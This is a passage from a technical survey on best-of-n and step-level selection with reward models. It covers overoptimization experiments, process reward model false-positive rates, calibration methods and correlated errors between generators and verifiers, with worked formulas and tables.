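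### Overoptimization in experiments

The best-known evidence that best-of-n can do harm predates these theories. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models, called proxies, to imitate its preferences. They then selected answers with a proxy and scored the selected answers with the gold model. As selection became stronger, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. They called this overoptimization and found it with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

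When training labels are noisy, best-of-n performance can start to fall at ordinary values of n. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues (2023) in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, which is about the rate at which human annotators disagree. Performance fell when best-of-n chose among more than 16 candidates.

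Khalaf and colleagues designed an experiment to make the true score decline. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and used a reward model's scores as the proxy. They set the true score equal to the proxy except among the highest-scoring answers, where it fell as the proxy rose. As the number of candidates grew, best-of-n first raised the true score and then lowered it, as the condition for harm predicts. When the reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, a softer selection rule, which picks high-scoring answers more often but not always, beat best-of-n by about 10% with roughly 50 or more candidates. They also trained small proxy models on preferences from a larger reward model, and in some runs the larger model's score declined too, even though no reversal was built in.

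Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They tested only one of the models on text from a language model, and its scores there looked approximately normal. Independent errors with such light tails would not cause overoptimization, so they think the errors Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed depend on quality. Strong selection may favor features that the proxy scores high and the gold model scores low. They don't rule out heavy-tailed errors in the original reward models.

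More training data should make a proxy safer to optimize, but the improvement is slow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat alignment as choosing from a set of normally distributed options with the help of M pairwise comparisons. Let K be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the generator's usual ones, a measure of how strongly selection changes the distribution. For best-of-n, K is at most ln n. They prove that the average gain in true quality over a random pick can't exceed

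τ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once n is well above 2pM, more candidates can't raise this limit. Doubling it at that point requires roughly the fourth power of the amount of data. They then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, and a law of this form explained between 97% and 99% of the variance in the gains. The limit concerns the best possible use of the data, so it predicts a plateau. Whether a particular verifier makes the choice worse beyond that point depends on how its errors relate to quality.

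### A proposed limit for step-level search

The experiments discussed so far selected among whole answers. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, study selection among reasoning steps and propose a maximum useful number of candidates. In their model, exactly one of the n candidates is correct, and its true quality is higher than the others' by Δ. Each candidate's score is its true quality plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ.

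The correct candidate has only one draw of noise, while the best of the n − 1 wrong candidates benefits from the luckiest of n − 1 draws. Its average advantage from luck is roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). Setting this equal to Δ gives the proposed limit:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²)).

The limit is about 3 candidates if Δ = σ, about 8 if Δ = 2σ and about 91 if Δ = 3σ. They expect searching over more candidates than this to make performance worse.

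They compared two scorers on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions on ten subjects that include mathematics, medicine and logic. One scorer was the generator's own perplexity, which measures how unpredictable it finds a text. The search preferred text with low perplexity. The other was the Math-Shepherd PRM, which scored only the latest step. Each beam search kept k paths and sampled k continuations from each, so k = 4 meant choosing four out of 16 candidates. The generators had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and each setting ran with three random seeds. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over subjects:

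| Scorer | Generator | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Change from k = 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 | +0.1 |
| Perplexity | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 | −5.4 |
| Perplexity | Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 | −3.9 |
| PRM | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 | +3.4 |
| PRM | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 | +6.2 |
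| PRM | Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 | +8.9 |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that the useful width is 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the PRM. With the same generators and search, the PRM helped and perplexity did not. The theory behind the proposed limit is less convincing than this practical finding.

### Does the theory predict harm?

The limit marks the point where the best wrong score overtakes the correct candidate's score on average. The correct candidate can still win beyond that point, and it wins much more often than a random pick would find it. Its chance of having the highest score is

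∫ φ(z) · Φ(z + Δ/σ)ⁿ⁻¹ dz,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. With Δ = σ and n = 16, far above the proposed limit of about 3, this is 26%. A random pick from the same pool is correct 6% of the time.

The chance of success falls from 76% with two candidates to 26% with 16. But the model allows only one correct candidate per pool, so the chance for a random pick falls proportionally more, from 50% to 6%. A real generator's share of correct steps doesn't shrink when it samples more. If each candidate independently has a 1-in-16 chance of being correct, and Δ still equals σ, choosing the best of 16 raises the chance of a correct step from 6% to about 23%. More candidates raise it further, because with equal noise a higher score always makes a step more likely to be correct. Yano and colleagues' theory gives the same result, since σ_w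 equals σ_c.

The formula also underestimates the number of candidates at which the average scores cross, because it uses the approximation √(2 ln n). For Δ = 2σ, they cross at about 28 candidates, but the formula gives 8. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is conservative and that search may still help beyond it.

Equal, independent noise does not explain the losses under perplexity, because with such noise even a scorer unrelated to quality would do no worse than a single sample. Selecting by perplexity may systematically favor some kinds of wrong step, such as fluent but empty ones, which would make it resemble the verifier with deceptive errors. The losses may also be partly chance. If the results at k = 1 and k = 4 are treated as independent, the drops for Llama and Mistral are only about 1.5 and 1.2 standard errors.

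Dalal and colleagues looked for direct evidence of harmful selection in 25 questions that Mistral answered correctly with k = 1 and incorrectly with k = 4. The wrong paths consistently had better perplexity scores than the correct ones. But a search that keeps the best-scoring paths will usually end with a better score than a single sample, whether its answer is right or wrong. A useful comparison would include the questions that only the wider search answered correctly. Dalal and colleagues also found that the scores of the two best candidates differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of 2,770 selections. Choosing between such close candidates is nearly random, which wastes computation but doesn't by itself make the chosen step worse than a single sample.

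The experiment doesn't test the formula for n̂ either, because Δ and σ were not measured. The useful widths are inferred from the accuracy results that they are supposed to explain. For the PRM, no turning point appeared. All three generators did best at k = 4, the widest search in the experiment. Wider searches needed too much compute, since a single subject and seed at k = 4 took about a week on one GPU. A decline could still begin at larger widths. In the example with 0.2% deceptive errors, the chance of choosing a correct step is 0.97 both at the peak and at n = 16, so a test that stopped at 16 candidates would miss the fall to 0.88 at 64.

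## How far do step verifiers overrate steps before any selection, and does calibration fix it?

Most of the calculations so far assumed a verifier with no baseline bias, meaning that its scores are right on average before any selection. Published PRMs have a large baseline bias. They accept most wrong steps on a difficult benchmark, and their scores are well above the share of rollouts that end in a correct answer. Calibration, which adjusts scores until they match observed frequencies, can remove much of the baseline bias but still leave most of the selection bias.

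### How many wrong steps do PRMs accept?

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compares verifiers on PRMBench, a benchmark that labels every step of a solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95% of the correct steps but also 69% of the wrong ones. ReasonEval-7B accepted 79% of the wrong steps.

How much baseline bias this causes depends on how many steps are correct. If we count an accepted step as 1 and a rejected one as 0, and for now take true quality to mean validity, the baseline bias is the share of steps accepted minus the share that are correct. The paper's precision of 89.4% implies that about 86% of the steps on PRMBench are correct. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepts 92% of all steps there, so its baseline bias is 0.06. With the same error rates, the bias would be 0.32 if half the steps were correct and 0.55 if a fifth were. The verifier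 therefore overrates steps most on hard problems, where the generator makes the most mistakes.

Stronger models accept fewer wrong steps. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of steps in open-ended, advanced mathematics, reports that GPT-5 accepted 94% of correct steps and rejected 79% of wrong ones. Weaker verifiers marked nearly every step as correct.

### Is label imbalance the cause?

An incorrect solution often contains many correct steps before its first mistake. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are. PRMs usually learn from such data with a cross-entropy loss, which compares each step's score only with that step's label, not with the scores of alternative steps. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this training biases a PRM towards "correct" and leads it to give high scores to fluent, plausible text.

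Bayes' rule gives the size of one part of this effect. Suppose a PRM is perfectly calibrated on a mix in which 73.1% of steps are correct, or odds of 2.72 to 1, and we then use it where only half the steps are correct. If correct and wrong steps otherwise look the same as before, the PRM's odds for every step should be divided by 2.72. A score of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, should become 0.60, so the PRM overrates that step by 0.20. This error adds to the baseline bias but doesn't change the order of the candidates.

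The paper's experiments suggest that imbalance is not the whole explanation. When Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was fine-tuned on pairs with one wrong step for every correct one, still using cross-entropy, its false-positive rate fell only from 69.3% to 67.0%. This doesn't rule out imbalance as the original cause, because a short round of fine-tuning may not undo what the PRM had already learned. But the 73% figure describes PRM800K, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was trained on other labels.

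### Training on pairs of steps

The remedy that Agrawal and colleagues propose, PRISM, trains the verifier to compare steps. Each training example is a pair of steps with the same prefix, one correct with score r⁺ and one wrong with score r⁻. The loss is

log(1 + e^(−(r⁺ − r⁻))),

which falls as the correct step moves further ahead. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Step-level best-of-n also depends only on how candidates from the same prefix compare, so this loss fits the task better than cross-entropy does.

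PRM800K provides about 26,000 such pairs. The team expands this to about 220,000 by taking later steps from the same solution and treating them as wrong next steps. For example, when solving a quadratic equation, writing down the roots before simplifying counts as wrong because it comes too early. Training starts with pairs in which the correct step scores much higher than the wrong one, then moves on to closer pairs. The team leaves out pairs in which the wrong step scores higher, since they make training unstable.

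Both choices have drawbacks. The omitted pairs are those where the verifier would pick the wrong step, so training skips the errors that most directly harm selection. PRISM also learns to give low scores to steps that jump ahead to a correct result, even though such steps may be very likely to succeed.

PRISM reduced the false-positive rate on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%, but it also reduced the share of correct steps accepted from 95.4% to 87.3%. A stricter threshold would also lower both numbers, but the paper's curves show that PRISM has a better trade-off than the original PRM at other thresholds too. On ProcessBench, however, the F1 score, which balances finding errors against passing correct solutions, fell from 77.2 to 77.0 on MATH problems and from 66.7 to 64.8 on olympiad problems.

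Agrawal and colleagues also report accuracy gains of up to 22% in beam search and up to 33% in whole-solution best-of-n. Both methods chose the final answer by a vote that weighted each solution in proportion to its score, so the best-of-n result doesn't show what happens when the highest-scoring solution is chosen outright. The beam search is closer to step-level selection because it used PRISM's scores to choose which partial solutions to keep.

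### A ceiling for verifiers that only accept or reject

Suppose a verifier can only accept or reject a step, and the system picks at random among the accepted candidates. If there are none, it picks at random among all of them. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, t the share of correct steps that the verifier accepts, and f its false-positive rate. A candidate is accepted with probability

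a = pt + (1 − p)f.

The chance that at least one of n candidates is accepted is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. From then on, the chosen step is simply a random accepted step, and the chance that it is correct is the verifier's precision:

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

More candidates can't raise the chance that the chosen step is correct above this ceiling. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on PRMBench, the ceiling is about 58% if half the candidates are correct and 26% if a fifth are. A few candidates are enough to get close to it. When half are correct, choosing from two raises accuracy from 50% to 56%, and choosing from four brings it within 0.1 percentage points of the ceiling.

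False positives matter much less when they are rare and there are few candidates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that they lower the chance of success by at most n·f, where n is the number of candidates and f is the false-positive rate, compared with a verifier that accepts the same share of correct candidates and no wrong ones. With f = 0.01 and eight candidates, the loss is at most 0.08. With f = 0.69 and two or more candidates, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1.

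The ceiling is easier to compare between verifiers when expressed as odds. The odds that an accepted step is correct are the original odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by t/f. The table applies this to the rates that Agrawal and colleagues report for PRMBench. PRMScore is the benchmark's overall score.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | PRMScore | Ceiling if half are correct | Ceiling if a fifth are correct |
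|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% | 60.0 | 55% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% | 65.5 | 58% | 26% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% | 64.3 | 63% | 30% |
| PRISM | 87.3% | 47.1% | 68.0 | 65% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 41.8% | 66.8 | 66% | 33% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% | 50.5 | 67% | 33% |

GenPRM-7B has the lowest PRMScore but the highest ceiling. It needs more candidates to reach that ceiling because it rejects almost half of the correct steps. When half the candidates are correct, it rejects every candidate in 14% of pools of four.

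Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false positives impose a ceiling, while false negatives (rejected correct steps) only slow the approach to it. The claim about false negatives is true only if there are no false positives. Otherwise, rejecting correct steps lowers t and therefore the ceiling. If PRISM had still accepted 95.4% of correct steps, its ceiling with half the candidates correct would be 67% instead of 65%.

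The calculation leaves out the graded scores that most PRMs give. Picking the highest-scoring step can do better than picking a random accepted step, but it can also do worse if some wrong steps get the very highest scores. The ceiling describes a PRM best when many of its scores cluster near 1.

The ceiling also applies to each prefix separately. If 80% of candidates are correct in half the prefixes and 20% in the rest, the ceilings for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B are 85% and 26%, or 55% on average. Its precision over all accepted steps would be 58%, which slightly overstates the average ceiling. The ceiling for hard prefixes may be even lower, because acceptance rates change with difficulty. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 verifiers on whole responses and found that they accepted fewer of the correct responses to harder problems, but showed no consistent trend in rejecting wrong ones.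 If t fell from 0.95 to 0.80 in the hard prefixes, their ceiling would drop from 26% to 22%.

A false positive can also do more harm than a missed correct answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) calculates the best number of attempts for a system that samples programs until a verifier accepts one. If accepting a wrong program does ten times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the best number is zero for almost every model it compares.

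### How much do PRMs overestimate the chance of success?

Park and colleagues compared PRM scores with success probabilities estimated from rollouts. They sampled eight solutions to each question from a generator, then eight rollouts from the end of every step. They did this for six generators with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on MATH500 and 60 harder problems from the AIME competition.

They summarize the mismatch with the expected calibration error. To compute it, they group steps with similar scores, find the gap between the average score and the average success rate in each group, and average the sizes of the gaps. The error equals the baseline bias if scores are too high in every group, and is larger if they are too low in some. The table shows the error of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B before and after the calibration described below.

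| Generator | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Overestimates accounted for 71% to 92% of the original squared error on MATH500 and at least 96% on AIME.

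Some of this overrating comes from the difference between whether a step is valid and how likely it is to lead to a correct answer. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was trained mainly to judge correctness, but Park and colleagues read its score as a probability of success. A correct first step on an AIME problem deserves a high validity score even if a small generator will almost certainly fail later, and the PRM has no information about which generator will continue.

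Results for Math-Shepherd, a PRM trained on rollouts, fit this explanation. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) measured the same kind of error and found it lower for Math-Shepherd than for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with all six generators on both benchmarks. With R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, for example, it was 0.22 against 0.77. The two PRMs also differ in other ways, so the labels may not be the only reason.

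Yet the PRM with the smaller calibration error was worse at selecting solutions. When Park and colleagues used both PRMs for whole-solution best-of-64 on MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had the larger calibration error, gave higher accuracy for five of the six generators. With Llama-3.2-1B as the generator, accuracy was 47.6% with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 38.0% with the other PRM.

### Calibration by quantile regression

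To calibrate a PRM, Park and colleagues replaced its single output with three, which estimate the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. They fine-tuned it on rollouts for 500 questions from the MATH training set. For a quantile β, an estimate r and an observed success rate y, the loss is

β · max(0, y − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − y).

At β = 0.1, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size. The PRM minimizes this loss by predicting a value that the true success rate exceeds about 90% of the time.

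Methods simpler than fine-tuning rescale all scores with one fixed curve. They helped when a PRM was too optimistic by a similar amount everywhere, but often failed on AIME after being fitted to easier problems. Fine-tuning can use the problem's text and the step's position, so it can lower some scores more than others.

The low errors on AIME after calibration don't prove that the PRM can distinguish good steps from bad ones there. Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of these problems, so a PRM that scored every step close to zero would have almost no calibration error. Park and colleagues acknowledge that measures based on groups of scores can give good results for a constant prediction.

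Calibration was clearly useful for setting sampling budgets. Park and colleagues applied their budget formula to the PRM's score for the question alone, with a target of 99% and a limit of 64 solutions. The uncalibrated scores were so inflated that the system sampled about one solution per question, which removed the benefit of best-of-n. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on MATH500 was 22.8% with these scores, compared with 47.6% for a fixed 64 samples. Using the calibrated 10% quantile raised it to 46.2% with 64% of the full budget. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the calibrated quantile gave 83.7% with 23% of the budget, compared with 85.4% for the full 64 samples.

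In these tests, the calibrated PRM decided only how many solutions to sample, and the original PRM still chose among them, so calibration couldn't fix a poor ranking. When ReasonEval-7B chose among 64 solutions by R1-Qwen-7B, accuracy on MATH500 was 62.8%, compared with 75.6% for a single solution. Calibrated budgets reduced the number of solutions to about 11 on average, which raised accuracy to 70.2%, still below that of a single solution.

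### Calibration by optimal transport

Quantile regression estimates only the quantiles chosen before training, and the estimates can be inconsistent, for example when the 60% quantile comes out below the 50% quantile. Ma and colleagues use optimal transport to avoid both problems. Optimal transport turns one probability distribution into another while moving probability as little as possible. For distributions on a line, the optimal map preserves order and matches each quantile of the first to the same quantile of the second. They train a network to learn this map from the PRM's scores to observed success rates, taking the PRM's internal state into account. This gives a complete distribution for each step's success probability.

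With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, this reduced the Brier score (the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome) by 66% on average on AIME. Their version of quantile regression reduced it by 47%. On MATH500, the reductions were 44% and 25%, but those figures include results on questions from the training set.

The comparison doesn't show that optimal transport beats the method of Park and colleagues. Ma and colleagues trained only a linear layer for their quantile regression, without fine-tuning the PRM itself. Their calibration error after this training was 0.43 for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, while Park and colleagues report 0.07. The two papers also report different errors before calibration for the same PRM and generator, 0.77 and 0.51, so their results are hard to combine.

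Both methods can make a PRM's scores less accurate. On AIME, optimal transport raised the Math-Shepherd PRM's Brier score by 52% on average, and quantile regression raised it by 62%. Ma and colleagues warn that calibration can't recover useful estimates from a PRM that ranks steps poorly, and that their method is sensitive to differences between the training and test problems.

Other researchers build the uncertainty into the PRM from the start. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) trains a PRM to score conservatively on questions about images. The paper reports lower calibration error than a standard PRM on all four of its benchmarks, and much less overestimation.

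### Why calibration over all prefixes is not enough

A score is globally calibrated if the true quality of all steps scored 0.70 averages 0.70, and likewise for every other value. Such a score has no baseline bias, but it can still overrate the selected step, because selection compares steps that continue the same prefix, while calibration averages over many prefixes.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that prefixes differ in difficulty, so that the mean quality of their candidates is normally distributed across prefixes with standard deviation δ = 0.30. Every prefix follows the running example, with τ = σ = 0.10, 16 candidates and independent normal errors that average zero. Each prefix counts equally, and the calibration uses steps sampled at random, before any selection.

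Over all prefixes together, true quality has a variance of δ² + τ² = 0.10, and scores have a variance of 0.11. Global calibration replaces each score with the average true quality of all steps that have that score. In this model, it moves every score towards the overall mean, keeping a fraction

R = (δ² + τ²)/(δ² + τ² + σ²) = 0.10/0.11 ≈ 0.91

of the distance. Within one prefix, the right fraction is the reliability, r = 0.50, and the right point to move towards is that prefix's own mean.

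The winner's raw score is about 0.25 above its prefix's mean. Global calibration keeps 91% of this lead, or 0.227, but only half of it, 0.125, is real. Averaged over all prefixes, the overstatement that remains is

(R − r) · √(τ² + σ²) · κ(n) ≈ 0.41 × 0.25 ≈ 0.10.

Without calibration it was 0.125, so more than four fifths of the selection bias is still there. The outcome depends on how much prefixes differ:

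| Standard deviation of difficulty between prefixes (δ) | Overstatement of the winner of 16 after global calibration |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.014 |
| 0.10 | 0.042 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 |
| 0.30 | 0.102 |

If all prefixes are equally difficult, global calibration gives the correct posterior mean and the bias disappears. The more prefixes differ, the more of the variation in scores reflects real differences in difficulty, so the scores look reliable overall and calibration hardly changes them. The numbers are only illustrative, since a normal distribution this wide puts about 11% of true qualities below 0 or above 1.

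The bias is also larger in harder prefixes, where recognizing the need to backtrack matters most. If the overall mean is 0.50, the calibrated score overstates the winner by 0.13 in a hard prefix with a mean of 0.20, but by only 0.07 in an easy one with a mean of 0.80.

*Lost in the Funnel* (2026) states that, in general, calibration survives selection if an item's selection depends only on its own score and random chance. A rule that keeps every step scoring above 0.80 meets this condition, but best-of-n doesn't, because a step's chance of winning also depends on the other candidates' scores. Suppose two steps have a calibrated score of 0.70, but only one won its round. The winner's rivals scored lower, which suggests a harder prefix, so the winner's true quality is probably lower than the loser's.

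A PRM that takes the whole prefix as input could in principle estimate the prefix's difficulty and correct for it. Fine-tuned methods such as quantile regression may do some of this, but the usual measures of calibration can't show how much, because they pool steps from all prefixes. In the model above, a verifier that scored every candidate at the exact mean quality for its prefix would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between candidates. Its mean squared error would be 0.010, close to the 0.009 of the globally calibrated score, which achieves 71% of a perfect verifier's gain.

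The same problem affects AUROC, the probability that a random correct item scores higher than a random wrong one. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) splits AUROC into comparisons within one problem and comparisons between problems. A predictor that sees only the question scores exactly 0.5 within problems, which is chance level, but it can still reach a high overall AUROC if its scores track how hard the questions are. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) measured how well a reward model ranked whole solutions within each problem. The average was 0.865 on 83 programming problems but only 0.597 on 27 mathematics problems. On about 30% of the mathematics problems, the ranking was no better than chance.

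*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) defines a stricter standard, multicalibration, as calibration within each of several groups as well as overall. If every prefix were its own group, the calibrated score would satisfy the condition that global calibration does not ensure. That would take many rollouts for each prefix, so a practical system would have to group prefixes of similar difficulty. If grouping reduced δ from 0.30 to 0.10 within each group, the overstatement in the example would fall from 0.10 to 0.04.

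## What changes when the generator and the verifier share blind spots?

The normal model treats the verifier's errors on different candidates as independent and does not account for which mistakes the generator tends to make. But errors can be correlated in three ways. The verifier may misjudge all candidates from a prefix by the same amount, the generator may tend to make the mistakes that the verifier overrates, or a second verifier may overrate the same steps as the selector. These correlations have different effects, so a figure for "correlated errors" is hard to interpret without knowing which errors it compares.

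### An error common to all candidates

If the verifier scores every step sampled from a prefix too high by the same amount b, and b varies between prefixes, the error is part of the baseline bias. It adds b to the winning step's score but doesn't change which step wins.

Let c be the correlation between the verifier's errors on two candidates from the same prefix. If b is the only cause of this correlation, it accounts for a share c of the error variance, and only the remaining 1 − c counts as verifier noise in the formula for selection bias. In the running example, with a quality spread of 0.10 and a total error of 0.10, setting c = 0.5 reduces the noise variance σ² from 0.010 to 0.005. With 16 candidates, the selection bias is then 0.072 instead of 0.125, and the winner's true quality is 0.644 instead of 0.625. Measuring a verifier's error over many prefixes and putting all of it into the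 formula therefore overestimates the selection bias.

The common error b affects the choice when steps from different prefixes compete, as in a beam search that keeps several paths. In that case, b differs between candidates, so it acts like ordinary noise.

There is little evidence on how large the common part is for PRMs. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured a related quantity for much simpler verifiers, programs that compare a final answer with a reference answer. A small Qwen model wrote eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics problems. The checkers' errors on two answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, so eight answers gave about as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots. Xin notes that the correlation may reflect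 problem difficulty as well as answer format. Such errors can also affect the ranking. For example, a checker that rejects every answer in an unusual format gives correct answers in that format the same score as wrong ones.

### Mistakes that the generator makes and the verifier overrates

A verifier's blind spot does harm only if the generator produces steps that fall into it. Suppose a share w of the candidates are wrong, and these wrong steps are of several kinds. Let g_k be the share of wrong steps that belong to kind k, and a_k the chance that the verifier gives such a step a top score. The share of all candidates that are deceptive errors is then

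d = w · Σ g_k · a_k.

For example, suppose 60% of candidates are wrong and there are 30 kinds of mistake, one of which the verifier always overrates. It never overrates the others. If the generator makes all 30 kinds equally often, d is 0.60/30, or 2%. If the overrated kind makes up a sixth of the generator's mistakes, d is 10%, even though the verifier is the same. On a benchmark with equal numbers of all 30 kinds, the verifier would overrate 3% of the mistakes, but it overrates 17% of the second generator's mistakes.

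In the earlier example of rare errors that outscore correct steps, 40% of the candidates are correct and d is 2%. For any d, the same calculation gives

chance of choosing a correct step = (1 − d)ⁿ − (0.6 − d)ⁿ.

| Deceptive errors (d) | Best n | Chance of a correct step at best n | Chance at n = 16 | Worse than a random pick from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 0.85 | 0.72 | n = 46 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.72 | 0.44 | n = 18 |
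| 10% | 3 | 0.60 | 0.19 | n = 9 |

Raising the share from 2% to 10% lowers the best number of candidates from six to three and the highest achievable chance from 0.85 to 0.60. A test on randomly chosen candidates would barely reveal the problem, because the baseline bias rises only from 0.17 to 0.22, while the overstatement for the best of 16 rises from 0.12 to 0.74.

The table uses the same share of deceptive errors for every prefix. If these errors are concentrated in some prefixes, large pools reduce the average chance of a correct choice by less. Suppose half the prefixes have a share of 20% and the other half have none. The average share is still 10%, but the average chance of a correct choice at n = 16 is 0.51 instead of 0.19. The chance is nearly 1 for the unaffected prefixes and about 0.03 for the others.

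### Errors that two verifiers share

A second verifier can rescore the selected step. The second score has no selection bias if the two verifiers' errors are independent, because the selection did not depend on the second verifier's error, but some of the bias returns if the errors are correlated.

Let the selector's error on a step be e, with standard deviation σ₁, and the second verifier's error be f, with standard deviation σ₂. Both average zero over all candidates and are independent of true quality, and their correlation within a prefix is ρ. For normally distributed errors, the average value of f among steps with a given e is

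ρ · (σ₂/σ₁) · e.

The selection bias is the winner's average e. The second verifier therefore overstates the winner's quality by ρ · σ₂/σ₁ times that bias, or simply ρ times the bias if the two verifiers are equally noisy. In the running example with 16 candidates, the winner's true quality is 0.625 on average. The selector scores it at 0.75 on average, a bias of 0.125. At ρ = 0.6, the second verifier scores it at 0.70 on average, which is still 0.075 too high. Using the gap between the two scores to estimate the selection bias would give 0.05, less than half the actual bias.

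The fraction depends on how noisy the second verifier is, but not on the number of candidates. With σ₂ twice σ₁ and ρ still 0.6, the second estimate is 0.15 too high, a larger overestimate than the selector's own.

### Same model, same family, other family

The studies that directly test whether verifiers miss the mistakes of related generators use whole answers, so applying their results to single steps is an inference. The verifiers in these studies are mostly general language models that write out a judgment, whereas a process reward model (PRM) is trained to score. A single step also gives a verifier less text to judge.

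*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, covering 37 models from seven families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and nine benchmarks that range from Sudoku and competition mathematics to factual recall. Each verifier reads a problem and a solution, then reasons before accepting or rejecting the solution. The study distinguishes between models checking their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families.

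To compare the settings, the team defines verifier gain as the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy. As derived earlier, when a verifier only accepts or rejects, its precision is the upper limit on the system's accuracy. The gain is therefore the most that filtering can add when the system keeps sampling until the verifier accepts something. In a test on 144 pairs of models with up to ten attempts per problem, the gain predicted the actual improvement well.

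Self-checking gave the smallest gains on average and checking solutions from other model families gave the largest, though the paper shows these averages only in charts, without exact values. More accurate models didn't gain more from checking themselves, and they were more likely to accept wrong solutions from their own family. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own. When similarity was measured by the probability the verifier assigns to the generator's text, the slope of the false-positive rate against similarity was 0.24 within families and 0.46 across them. The slope for gain was close to zero (0.04) within families and −0.18 across them.

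These comparisons don't isolate shared blind spots, because the gain also depends on how accurate the generator is. With p for the generator's accuracy, t for the share of correct answers accepted and f for the false-positive rate,

gain = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f).

A verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.5 improves accuracy by 14 percentage points if the generator is right half the time, but by only 4 points if it is right 90% of the time. A strong model that checks itself is checking an accurate generator, while models from other families are, on average, less accurate. The strong model would therefore show a larger gain when checking other families' models, even if it accepted wrong answers at the same rate regardless of which model wrote them.

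Another possible reason for the small gains from self-checking is that some models already check their work while solving, which leaves fewer easy mistakes for a later check to find. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

### Stronger generators make less obvious mistakes

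*Variation in Verification* also tested how the generator's strength affects error detection. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern held for nearly all 15 verifiers and in all three subject areas. Weak generators often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. Strong ones tend to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

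The pair with the 17% rate also shares a developer, Alibaba, so model family may account for part of the drop. But the wider pattern means that a verifier can miss a generator's mistakes even when the two models aren't closely related. A better generator also doesn't necessarily get fewer wrong answers past the verifier. Suppose the weaker generator is wrong 60% of the time and the stronger one 30%. At the rates above, the verifier would accept wrong answers in 19% of the weaker generator's attempts and 25% of the stronger one's.

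### Are models more lenient towards their own errors?

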